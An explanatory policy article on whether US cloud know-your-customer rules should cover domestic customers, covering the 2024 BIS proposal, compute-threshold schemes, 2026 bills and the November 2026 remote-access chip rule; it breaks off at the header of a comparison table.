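# Should US cloud know-your-customer rules cover domestic as well as foreign customers?

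## The 2024 proposed rule and what it asked of American customers

On 29 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud infrastructure. KYC rules require a business to establish who its customers are, and the National Law Review compared the proposal to the rules for banks. Cloud infrastructure, or infrastructure as a service (IaaS), is computing power, storage and networking that one company rents to others over the internet. Unlike other online services, it lets customers run software of their own choosing on the rented machines. The proposed rule would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. BIS said they would not have to verify the identity of their American customers, but the text of the rule is less clear on this point.

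### From the 2021 order to the 2024 proposal

The rule began with Executive Order 13984, which President Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. His national security advisor described it as closing a longstanding loophole in American cloud services (*Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien*, 2021). Hackers abroad were renting American servers, working from them, and moving to new ones before investigators could get records through legal process. According to the order, foreign resellers, which are businesses abroad that buy American cloud capacity and sell it on, also made such customers harder to trace (Trump, *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*). The order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose regulations.

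The order's opening paragraph is about verifying "persons obtaining an IaaS account", with no mention of nationality. Section 1, which contains the instruction, narrows this to "a foreign person that obtains an Account" because of the threat the order addresses and the law it relies on. The order rests on a national emergency, first declared in April 2015, over cyberattacks launched or directed from abroad. Its legal authority comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president regulate certain transactions involving a foreign interest during such an emergency. Whether IEEPA could support checks on purely domestic customers is disputed, but the White House did not need to settle that question in 2021 because the stated threat was foreign.

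Commerce missed the 180-day deadline. In September 2021 it requested comments before publishing any draft text, and it received 21, many in favour of checking every customer. According to the comments, providers had no uniform set of questions for new customers, though they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment.

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, a broad order on artificial intelligence, then added two duties for providers. They were to report to Commerce when a foreign person used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, and to make sure that their foreign resellers also verified foreign customers. Both duties again applied only to foreign persons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covered both orders in one proposal, with comments due by 29 April 2024. In the preamble to that proposal, *Taking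 Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), BIS cited the orders' wording as its reason for leaving American customers unverified. BIS also said in its press release, as relayed in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*, that other industries already faced similar requirements.

### How the checks would work

Every American provider would have to write and follow a customer identification program (CIP), a procedure for collecting and verifying customers' identity information. The program could vary with the provider's size, products and risks, but would have to meet minimum requirements.

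Much of the argument over American customers depends on the difference between collecting a customer's identifying details and verifying that they are true. A provider collects details when its sign-up form asks for a name and card number, and it verifies the name if it then compares it with a passport or company register.

BIS listed the details that providers would have to collect:

- name and address
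- means and source of payment
- email address and telephone number
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses from which the customer uses or administers the account

BIS left national identification numbers off its list of identifying details, although the 2021 order had included them, because it judged that checking them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary. According to the preamble, the list was a minimum for all prospective customers, including Americans. The regulatory text, reproduced in the policy database AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), is narrower. Proposed section 7.302(d)(1)(iii) makes the list compulsory only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. For everyone else, the paragraph before it in the rule lets each provider choose which details it needs to tell who is American. American customers would have to provide some information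 under either version, and everything on the list under the preamble's version. BIS evidently expected providers to end up with data on Americans, because it asked for comments on whether they should have to delete it securely.

The provider would next have to determine whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner, for this purpose, is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. The rule would stop covering the account only if the customer and every beneficial owner were US persons, so one foreign beneficial owner would be enough to keep it covered.

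For accounts the rule still covered, the provider would have to verify the identity of the foreign customer and any foreign beneficial owners before opening the account. It could use documents, other methods, or both, as long as it reasonably believed it knew who the customer was. If it still doubted a business customer's identity, it would have to look further into the individuals behind the business. Its written program would also have to specify when, if verification failed, it would refuse an account, allow restricted use while checks continued, or close an existing account. Customers would have to report new beneficial owners, and providers would have to recheck customer information periodically.

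Providers would keep the resulting records for at least two years after an account closed or was last used. BIS chose that period to give law enforcement time to request the records. Each year, providers would certify their programs to Commerce and report on the customers they had failed to verify.

An American reseller would count as a provider, with its own duty to sort and verify customers, although it could adopt its supplier's program by agreement. Including resellers makes the number of affected firms hard to estimate. Bureau of Industry and Security staff estimated between 25 and 1,837, but the upper figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably do not sell cloud capacity. An American supplier would be responsible for its foreign resellers. It would have to ensure that each one kept a program of the same standard, give Commerce a copy within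 ten days of a request, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had failed to fix problems.

A provider could avoid most of these requirements by showing that it had a good system for detecting and stopping abuse. The Secretary of Commerce would decide after consulting the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs, and could give credit for cooperating with law enforcement and for joining an industry consortium that shared threat data. An exempt provider would not have to follow the customer identification rules but would still have to file the reports on AI training.

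Those reports are a separate mechanism. A provider that knew of a transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that could result in the training of a large AI model of the relevant kind would have 15 days to tell Commerce. Knowledge would include awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of the facts. The report would identify the foreign person and give the estimated number of computational operations, the start and end dates, the type of chips used, and the precautions against theft of the finished model. BIS did not set an amount of computing power above which the duty would apply. It planned to define the relevant models in later interpretive rules, and mentioned computing power as one possible criterion.

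### Whether Americans would escape verification

In the preamble, BIS wrote that providers need not verify the identity of customers whose accounts were opened by or on behalf of a US person, unless a foreign beneficial owner later joins the account or somebody resells all or part of it to a foreign person.

Section 7.302 is hard to reconcile with the preamble. Paragraph (d)(1)(i) matches it in letting an account leave the scheme once the provider "determines" that the customer and all beneficial owners are US persons. But the same paragraph requires the provider to use reasonable due diligence to ascertain the true identity of anyone who claims to be a US person, which seems hard to do without verifying something. Paragraph (d)(2)(iv) goes further. Under it, the account leaves the scheme if the provider "verifies" that the customer and all beneficial owners are US persons, and the provider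 must use the same documentary and other procedures that apply to foreigners.

One can partly reconcile the passages. Paragraph (d)(2)(iv) may only be a way to end checks on people whom a provider first treated as foreign but who turn out to be American. The rule's definition of a CIP supports this reading, since it separates collecting information about "customers" from verifying "foreign customers". On that reading, most Americans would fill in a form, and the provider would check further only if something did not fit, such as an American address with a foreign payment card.

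However the proposal is interpreted, it still included a due-diligence duty, and section 7.302 sets no standard for how much diligence is reasonable. A provider that did too little would risk a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, so a cautious provider might well decide to check every customer's documents. Better drafting would not entirely remove the difficulty, because a rule that applies only to foreigners needs some way of telling who is foreign, and a hacker who wants to avoid the rule will claim to be American. The proposal therefore did cover domestic customers, though the duty was lighter and much vaguer than the one for foreigners.

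### Who counts as a US person

The definition, which BIS took over from the 2021 order, has four branches. A US person is any of the following:

- a US citizen
- a lawful permanent resident, as immigration law defines the term
- an entity organized under federal law or the law of any jurisdiction within the United States, including its foreign branches
- any person located in the United States

The last two branches are wider than the everyday meaning of "American". A company formed in any US state is a US person even if all its owners live abroad. A foreign student or visiting engineer is a US person while in the country, because the definition sets no minimum stay. Since "person" includes entities, the fourth branch could arguably cover a foreign company with an office in New York. But a subsidiary that an American company forms and runs abroad is a foreign person when it rents servers,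 while an overseas branch of the same company is not.

The beneficial-owner test stops a foreign buyer from avoiding verification simply by forming an American company. An example shows how far it goes. Suppose five people living abroad, none of them a US citizen or permanent resident, form a Delaware company in which each holds 20 percent. They hire an American manager to run it, and the company applies for a cloud account.

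A Delaware company with an American manager and five investors, each holding 20 percent, is a US person because it is incorporated in Delaware. No investor reaches the 25 percent ownership threshold, so none is a beneficial owner on that ground. (If one person controlled two of the stakes, that person would be above the threshold at 40 percent, since the test counts what a person "owns or controls".) The manager runs the company and so presumably exercises substantial control, which also makes someone a beneficial owner. Because the customer and its only beneficial owner are both US persons, the provider would release the account without verifying any of the five investors, who together own the whole company.

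If four investors each held 25 percent, all four would be foreign beneficial owners and the provider would have to verify each of them. Adding a fifth equal investor would reduce each share to 20 percent, and none of the five would then count as a beneficial owner.

The control test could still cover the five-investor company. If one investor gave the manager instructions, that investor might exercise substantial control whether it owned 20 percent of the company or 2 percent. But BIS had not settled what "substantial control" meant and asked for comments. It is unclear whether a right to dismiss the manager or veto the budget would be enough. The provider would also rely largely on what the company told it, checked by whatever due diligence the provider thought reasonable.

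It is also unclear whether a provider would have to report a large AI model that the same company trained for its investors. The training would seem to be a transaction on behalf of foreign persons, which a provider with knowledge of it must report. But section 7.302 releases the account from the whole subpart, including the reporting duty. The best answer in the text is that paragraph (d)(1)(i) releases only an account opened "for use by that U.S. person", and an account meant for the investors' use arguably doesn't qualify.

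### Where the rule stands in December 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the two orders behind the proposal, on 20 January 2025. The other, Executive Order 13984, appears to remain in force. His notice of 24 March 2026 continuing the cyber emergency lists Order 13984 among the steps taken under it, and records the revocation of Order 14110 but not of Order 13984 (Federal Register, 2026). The proposed requirement to verify foreign customers therefore still has its original basis. The AI-training reports and the detailed duties regarding foreign resellers came from the revoked order, so BIS would probably have to drop them or find another authority before it could finish the rule.

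There is little sign that Commerce is trying to finalize the customer-identification rule. The last clear movement came in the government's fall 2024 regulatory agenda, which listed the rule at the final-rule stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). The rule is missing from the proposed and final rules that the same outlet listed from the next agenda in *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). That list does include a different cloud computing rule, which concerns products from suppliers controlled by foreign adversaries. *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes that rule and names two export-control proposals that Commerce had withdrawn, but the customer-identification rule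 is not one of them. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 gives three priorities for BIS: AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones.

As of December 2026, the proposed rule is most likely pending but dormant. Its absence from a list of active rules does not mean it was withdrawn, because the agenda has a separate category of long-term actions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* explains that this category covers rules on which an agency expects to do nothing within twelve months. Two policy trackers also record no outcome. AGORA, whose copy of the text dates from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and the last event in Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024) is the close of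 comments on 29 April 2024. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips is a separate measure. Unless BIS issues a final version, the proposal does not require American providers to check any customers, foreign or domestic.

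## Proposals to check large customers whatever their nationality

Under the BIS proposal, a cloud provider first determines whether a customer is foreign. Some researchers would have providers first check how much computing power the customer is buying. The most detailed plan of this kind, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, appeared in October 2023, three months before the BIS proposal. In it, Janet Egan (then at the Harvard Kennedy School) and Lennart Heim (then at the Centre for the Governance of AI) recommended KYC checks on anyone who rents enough computing power to build one of the most advanced AI models.

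### How the Egan and Heim scheme would work

The scheme depends on a compute threshold, the amount of computing above which a duty applies. Egan and Heim measured it in operations, the total number of calculations that a customer's chips perform over a project. They chose this measure because the most capable models tend to come from the largest training runs, and they feared that future models could automate cyberattacks or help non-experts make biological weapons. They suggested starting at the amount of computing used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of the time. Government and industry would review the figure regularly.

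Cloud companies bill for AI chips by the hour, so they can convert a customer's bill into a maximum number of operations. Egan and Heim wanted warnings at points such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, so that the provider could finish its checks before the customer crossed it. A customer who reached the threshold unchecked would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few customers to take providers by surprise, because anyone who wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff first.

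The checks are more demanding than those BIS later proposed. The provider would collect a company's proof of incorporation, registered office, tax number and lists of directors and senior managers. For key personnel and every beneficial owner, it would also collect date of birth, nationality, home address and a government identification number, which BIS left off its list. It would verify these details against government registries, ask in general terms what the computing power was for, and watch for usage that did not match the stated purpose. It would also keep records of whom it had served or refused above the threshold.

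Providers would report a customer to the government only if it matched an official "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim's suggested factors include:

- a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organizations that need a licence to receive certain American technology
- strong links to a country of concern
- unclear sources of funding
- a request for far more computing power than the leading models of the day require

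A new unit in the Commerce Department would receive the reports, carry out spot checks, and be able to order a provider to suspend a customer. Egan and Heim opposed a general ban on Chinese use of American clouds. They wanted Commerce to bar organizations on the Entity List from using computing above the threshold without a licence, and to tighten the rules later if the reports justified it. They also hoped officials would learn which companies were working at the frontier of AI and discuss the risks with them. The reports may not achieve this for an American laboratory with clear funding and a large but not record-breaking order, because the provider would check such a customer and keep a file on it but would have no reason to report it.

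Egan and Heim never say outright that their scheme covers American customers, but it almost certainly does. It contains no exemption for them, and a customer doesn't need foreign links to be checked, although such links are a reason to report one. One stated benefit is that the government could verify whether leading AI companies were keeping their voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and the first seven companies to make those commitments were American. Egan and Heim also considered extending the scheme to technology companies that train models on their own machines.

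A provider could release the account of the Delaware company with five foreign investors under the BIS proposal, but Egan and Heim's scheme would require the company to identify itself, its directors and its manager as soon as it approached the threshold. The investors would still not count as beneficial owners, since the ownership test is the same, but a provider that could not tell where the money came from could report the company.

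Two months later, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan 2023), a comment to BIS on export controls, again recommended checks on above-threshold use whatever the customer's nationality. But it relied partly on a different way of covering Americans. Executive Order 14110 had by then paired the cloud reports on foreign customers with a duty on American AI developers to report on themselves, and Heim and Egan described the two duties together as the basis of a KYC scheme. Both duties ended when the order was revoked.

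The scheme protects customers' privacy by not requiring providers to look inside their work. A provider already knows the chip-hours, the type of cluster and the way its chips are connected, because these are in the order and the bill. Where providers need to compare their customer lists, Egan and Heim suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both lists without revealing the rest. These measures protect code and data fairly well, but they do less for the people whose home addresses and identification numbers the provider would hold. Egan and Heim acknowledged that the measures also leave the provider unable to confirm what a customer says it is doing.

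### Why a threshold narrows the burden

In their comment to BIS, Heim and Egan supported the first threshold in Order 14110, which was 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the numerical precision they assumed. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they assumed 40 percent utilization, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives:

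- operations per chip: 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^21
- chips needed: 10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000

This agrees with Heim and Egan's figure of at least 48,000 H100s for a 60-day run. The table compares that customer with one who rents a single server with eight of the same chips for the same 90 days, using Heim and Egan's price of $5 per chip-hour.

| | Training run at the threshold | One rented server |
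|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 32,000 | 8 |
| Operations in 90 days | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^22 |
| Share of the threshold | 100% | 0.025% |
| Approximate cost | $350 million | $86,000 |

The customer with one server would need almost a thousand years to reach the threshold. Even that customer is unusual, because most cloud use probably involves no advanced AI chips. In late 2023, Heim and Egan estimated that fewer than a dozen organizations trained models on this scale. They contrasted this with banking, where KYC applies to every customer and financial-crime compliance cost an estimated $56.7 billion in the United States and Canada in 2022.

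The number of customers above a fixed threshold would not stay that small. Egan and Heim expected the computing power used for training to keep doubling every six to twelve months. At that rate, the largest training runs would have grown between ninefold and eightyfold from October 2023 to December 2026. A threshold based on chip-hours would also cover companies that are not training anything. About 8,000 H100s serving a finished model for a year would pass 10^26 operations at the same utilization. Providers would need other evidence, such as patterns of network traffic, to distinguish the two uses. Even so, a rule that reached hundreds of such companies would leave out nearly everyone who rents a server.

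### What a threshold misses

A customer can try to stay below the threshold by splitting its work among providers. Some bank customers did the same with their payments when banks had to report transactions above $10,000. A developer that spread 10^26 operations evenly over three cloud companies would use a third of the threshold at each and would not set off even the 50 percent warning. Heim and Egan proposed that providers share information about customers approaching the threshold, but competitors who share customer information may run into antitrust law. Splitting a large training run is possible but technically difficult, because its chips have to exchange data constantly and work best in one cluster. A developer can avoid that difficulty by dividing a project into smaller models.

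Efficiency gains are harder to deal with. If better methods let a developer reach the same capability with a quarter of the operations, the run in the table would need 8,000 chips and fall far below the threshold. The government could lower the threshold to keep up, as Egan and Heim proposed, but each reduction would cover more customers and weaken the argument that the burden is small.

Some harmful uses need little computing power. Egan and Heim cited small models that raise concerns about biochemical weapons and models that help with targeted hacking, and they left these to other safeguards. A compute threshold would also miss almost all of the hackers whom the 2021 order was meant to catch, because they rent ordinary servers. Egan and Heim therefore suggested combining their scheme with the 2021 order, with light checks "across the board" and thorough ones above the threshold. Since the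 order covers only foreign persons, it is unclear whether the light checks would extend to Americans.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also treated the two aims separately. Their response to the 2024 proposal, *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, advised BIS to proceed only with customer identification for the time being and to explain more clearly which risks it wanted to address by monitoring AI training.

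### Other supporters of broad checks

Microsoft had proposed something similar in May 2023. Its *Governing AI* calls for licences both for developers of highly capable models and for the data centres they use. It expands banking's KYC principle into "KY3C": developers should know their cloud, companies that deal directly with customers should know those customers in sensitive cases, and the public should know which content AI produced. It also raises the option of having data-centre operators tell a regulator about large uses of computing power that look like training runs. The plan has no nationality limit, and its licences would apply to American developers such as OpenAI, whose models ran in Microsoft's own data centres. Microsoft accepted a compute threshold as a starting point, but thought it unlikely to last and wanted to replace it with a test of what models can do. The company had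 an interest in the outcome, since it could afford a licence more easily than a small competitor.

The White House also seemed to be considering a broad rule. In September 2023, the news site Semafor described a draft order that would have required cloud companies to report any customer who bought more than a set amount of computing power, according to PYMNTS's *Biden Administration Weighs Requiring Cloud Companies to Disclose Heavy Users*. The order President Biden signed the next month limited the cloud reports to foreign persons.

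The earliest support came from comments that Commerce collected in 2021, and most of what is known about these supporters has little to do with AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security summarized the 21 comments as generally in favour of verifying "all prospective customers". One commenter was the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios and wanted to find the people behind pirate websites. According to TorrentFreak's *MPA Wants Cryptocurrency Exchanges To Help Identify Online Pirates*, the association asked for checks on all customers because American businesses were a "non-negligible share" of offenders. It wanted providers to recheck identities, accept complaints about false ones, and close the accounts of customers who did not correct them. It also wanted the rule to cover domain registrars, payment processors, advertising networks and cryptocurrency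 exchanges, few of which rent out computing power.

Copyright holders returned to the subject in April 2024, asking Commerce to add domain registrars and registries to the new proposal and ideally to make them take down pirate domains, according to RightsTech's *Rightsholders Want U.S. KYC Proposal to Include Domain Name Services* (2024).

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre, took a more moderate position in 2021. In its *Comments on the Advanced Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking*, it supported a small set of initial checks, periodic rechecking, and freedom for providers to choose their own methods. It also urged the government to consider wider "know your business customer" rules, arguing that providers do not bear the full social cost of anonymous accounts.

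Support was not unanimous. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, called the order's verification section "particularly problematic" in its *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021), and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) wrote that the section fell short of its objectives. Other commenters doubted that checks would stop competent hackers. The 2021 comments are decent evidence that universal verification had organized support, but poor evidence for a compute threshold, because a pirate website would use far fewer than 10^26 operations.

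### Three arguments for including Americans

The most familiar argument is that a foreign buyer can avoid a foreign-only rule by acting through an American company. Its main premise comes from Egan and Heim, who expected malicious actors to keep hiding behind shell companies because advanced AI is so valuable, although they raised this as a threat to their own scheme, not as a reason to cover Americans. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, used a similar premise to argue against the BIS proposal, calling its checks on foreign persons and beneficial owners "easily circumventable" in its comment.

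Universal coverage would only partly solve this problem. It would remove the advantage of claiming to be American, but a front company with genuine Delaware papers and a real American director could pass an identity check under either rule. The rest of Egan and Heim's scheme might expose such a company, particularly the questions about funding and purpose. A provider can realistically ask a few very large customers those questions, but not everyone with an account.

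A separate argument is that domestic customers can also develop dangerous AI. Egan and Heim made it when they wrote about public safety and the commitments of American laboratories, and Microsoft made it when it warned that some developers would underestimate the risks or use AI as a weapon. The MPA's point about American pirates applies the same argument to a different harm. Because the argument does not depend on foreign evasion, it is the strongest reason for domestic coverage in its own right. It also takes the rule well beyond the foreign cyber threat on which the 2021 order rests, so the rule would probably need a different legal basis.

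The remaining, practical argument is that providers who checked everyone would not have to sort customers by nationality before deciding whom to verify. In 2021 the Commerce Department asked whether checks on foreigners would in practice have to cover all customers. The International Center for Law & Economics quoted that question and replied that some effect on American businesses was not enough reason to abandon verification. The centre was defending a side effect of checking foreigners more than recommending universal checks. The practical argument does not depend on foreign evasion either, since providers must sort honest customers too, though people who lie about their nationality make sorting harder.

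The strength of this argument depends on how many customers the rule covers. Separating foreign from domestic customers is a lot of work for a provider with millions of accounts, but verifying all those accounts could easily be more. For a few dozen customers above a compute threshold, separating them takes almost no effort. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, providers would have to record the nationality of beneficial owners anyway, to spot links to countries of concern.

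### Proposals from 2026

A House bill from Representative Josh Gottheimer, drafted in January 2026, follows the foreign-only approach. *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (Gottheimer 2026) would have Commerce require providers to verify their foreign customers and tell the intelligence agencies when anyone associated with certain foreign entities was using their services. Commerce would also have to report what percentage of all customers those entities made up, and American customers would be counted only in that total. The bill's title refers to training AI models, but the duty to verify has no compute threshold.

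In the spring, a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also called for cloud KYC in a letter in *Issues in Science and Technology*, "Closing the Remote Access Loop." The letter supports verifying whoever uses American cloud infrastructure and reporting to federal authorities. It does not specify whether this would include Americans. Its reasons all concern Chinese access to American chips, so it offers no separate case for covering domestic customers.

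Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would cover American AI developers without involving their cloud providers. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market, and enter it in a public registry. The bill defines these models by dangerous capabilities rather than computing power, which avoids the problem of falling training costs. The firm thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the end of the session.

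Warner's bill shows that Congress could address domestic AI risks without checking cloud customers. But the bill's duty begins shortly before release and depends on the developer coming forward, so a company that trained a dangerous model and kept it for its own use might never trigger it. A cloud provider would know about a training run large enough to produce such a model before the run started, and could report it even if the developer did not want the run reported.

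## Front companies and the 2026 remote-access rule

There appears to be no public case of a Chinese AI developer renting restricted chips through an American front company, meaning one that conceals whom it is buying for. Supporters of domestic checks often argue that a foreign buyer can rent computing power through an American company, but there is little public evidence for this. Chinese organizations do use advanced American chips over a network without possessing them, which is called remote access. In the documented cases, they either rented the chips openly or went through companies outside the United States.

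### Documented cases of remote access

In one of the best-known cases, Reuters reported in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an Amazon Web Services account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. American companies could not sell either chip to China without a licence. At $5 per chip-hour, that sum would pay for one server with eight H100s for about a month. The university bought the service through Yunda Technology, a Chinese intermediary, and it is unclear whose name was on the account or where the servers were. Reuters found at least 11 Chinese entities that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four of them named Amazon, and all four used Chinese intermediaries.

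Verifying the identities of Amazon's American customers would not have revealed the university, because no American customer was in the chain. The 2024 proposal's duties for foreign resellers might have revealed it if Yunda had counted as a foreign reseller.

Other deals were far larger and involved no concealment. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace article, describes several in which Chinese companies leased chips abroad. Chinese companies can also rent chips through an intermediary. Singapore-based Megaspeed used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast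 Asian entities to the Entity List on 23 November 2026 (Rhodium Group, *Recursive Self-Denial*, 2026).

| Chinese user | Who supplied the access | Where the chips were |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | Amazon, through a Chinese intermediary | Unclear |
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | An Indonesian data centre, which leased it about 2,300 Blackwell chips | Indonesia |
| Tencent | A Japanese cloud company, in a $1.2 billion deal for 15,000 B200 chips | Outside China; exact sites unclear |
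| Alibaba and ByteDance | Data centres that leased them Nvidia chips | Southeast Asia |
| Megaspeed's customers | Megaspeed, a Singapore company | Southeast Asia |

Checks on American customers would not have exposed any of these users, since none of them rented through an American company.

The access was also lawful, at least as most people then understood the law. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent one, and Tan notes that this was legal even if the data centre was in the United States. The legal status of older deals is now in some doubt. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026),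 the law firm Morrison Foerster warns that BIS's November rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about it.

Renting was legal, which may help explain why the public record contains no American front companies. A Chinese developer had little reason to rent through a Delaware company when it could sign a contract in its own name. Tan thinks Chinese companies are probably also renting from clouds inside the United States, but he finds much less information about it. He suspects they prefer other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. A successful front company would not appear in the public record, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

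### American front companies in related cases

American front companies do turn up in cases about smuggled chips, where buying directly is illegal. In November 2025, the Justice Department charged four people with illegally exporting Nvidia chips to China. It alleged that they had bought the chips through a Florida company that presented itself as a real-estate business. In a separate case announced the next month, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling.

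These cases make it plausible that foreign buyers would use American companies to rent chips if renting became illegal. They also suggest that identity checks alone might not catch them. According to prosecutors, the Florida company belonged to a US citizen and a Chinese national who lived in California. Both would have been US persons under the 2024 proposal, the second because he was in the country. A cloud provider that verified them would have found two real people with American addresses. To discover the scheme, it would have had to ask why a real-estate company wanted AI chips and who was paying for them.

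The closest case in cloud computing involved hacking, the threat that the 2021 order was meant to address, rather than restricted AI chips. In 2023, the security company Halcyon reported that Cloudzy, a hosting company registered in the United States, almost certainly operated from Tehran and supplied servers to ransomware gangs and state-backed hackers. Cloudzy would have looked like a domestic customer to an American supplier, but the 2024 proposal would already have required the supplier to verify any Iranian owner Cloudzy disclosed. Verifying domestic customers too would have helped only if the supplier had independently checked what Cloudzy told it. The case supports closer checks on American resellers more than checks on every American customer.

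### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the overseas route on 19 November 2026, when it published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule that takes effect at once while the agency collects comments. A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5. Country Group D:5 covers countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

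The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia starts selling significant computing power to a Chinese company after its chips arrive, it needs a licence from that point. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

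BIS defines a significant volume as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is processing. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and a B200, one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, about 4,500 trillion. This gives:

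- H100: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP, so the threshold is about 758 chips
- B200: 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 TPP, so the threshold is about 333 chips

Tencent's 15,000 B200s would amount to 45 times the threshold, and INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips to about seven times the threshold if they performed like B200s. The Shenzhen University purchase would fall far below it unless the same data centre had other Chinese customers whose use counted towards the total.

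This threshold is much lower than the one Heim and Egan supported for training runs. It also measures how much capacity a customer can use at once, while theirs measures how many operations a customer performs over a project. At 40 percent utilization, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A customer cannot stay under a capacity threshold by stopping early, but it could try to spread its chips over several sites. The rule therefore adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole.

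The new rule itself requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. A data centre that checked only customers that disclosed Chinese ownership would miss those that hid it. An American company that rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia may therefore have to answer questions about its owners that it wouldn't face at home.

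### Whether it reaches American data centres

The rule almost certainly does not cover data centres inside the United States, even though BIS wrote in the preamble that the control applies to chips destined for data centres "wherever located". The rule requires a licence only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. An export takes an item out of the United States, and a reexport takes it from one foreign country to another. The export regulations define an in-country transfer as a change of user or use within a single foreign country.

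A company that buys chips from an American supplier and installs them in Virginia does none of these things. Tan made the same point before the rule came out, saying that sales to companies operating in the United States are not exports, even when the buyer has a foreign parent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's stated purpose also fits this reading, since its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for AI, refers to data centres "in third countries".

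Linked data centres may be an exception in practice. If an American operator ran a site in Virginia and another in Malaysia as a single system, it is unclear whether the Virginia chips would count towards the threshold. If they did, the operator would have a reason to check who was using them.

Otherwise, a company in Shanghai can still rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia under its own name, while a data centre that supplied the same chips from Malaysia would need a licence. Tan had warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to consider American ones. Rhodium Group has since modelled a scenario in which President Trump directs Chinese remote access through the largest American cloud companies. In either case, Chinese companies could rent openly, which would make checks on foreign customers more useful but strengthen the case for checking American customers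 much less.

In a separate rule in January 2026, BIS set conditions for licensing some chip exports to China. One condition, published in the Federal Register, is that the final recipient use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from gaining remote access. A Chinese data centre that receives chips on those terms must therefore screen its remote users, but neither that condition nor the November rule imposes a similar duty on data centres in the United States.

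### Two tests of foreign ownership

Under the 2024 proposal, foreign ownership depends on a customer's individual beneficial owners, while under the November rule's ultimate-parent test it depends on where the company at the top of the ownership chain has its headquarters. The table applies both tests to four hypothetical customers, each headquartered and managed in the United States. The middle column shows results based on ownership alone.

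| Customer | 25 percent ownership test | Ultimate-parent test |
|---|---|---|
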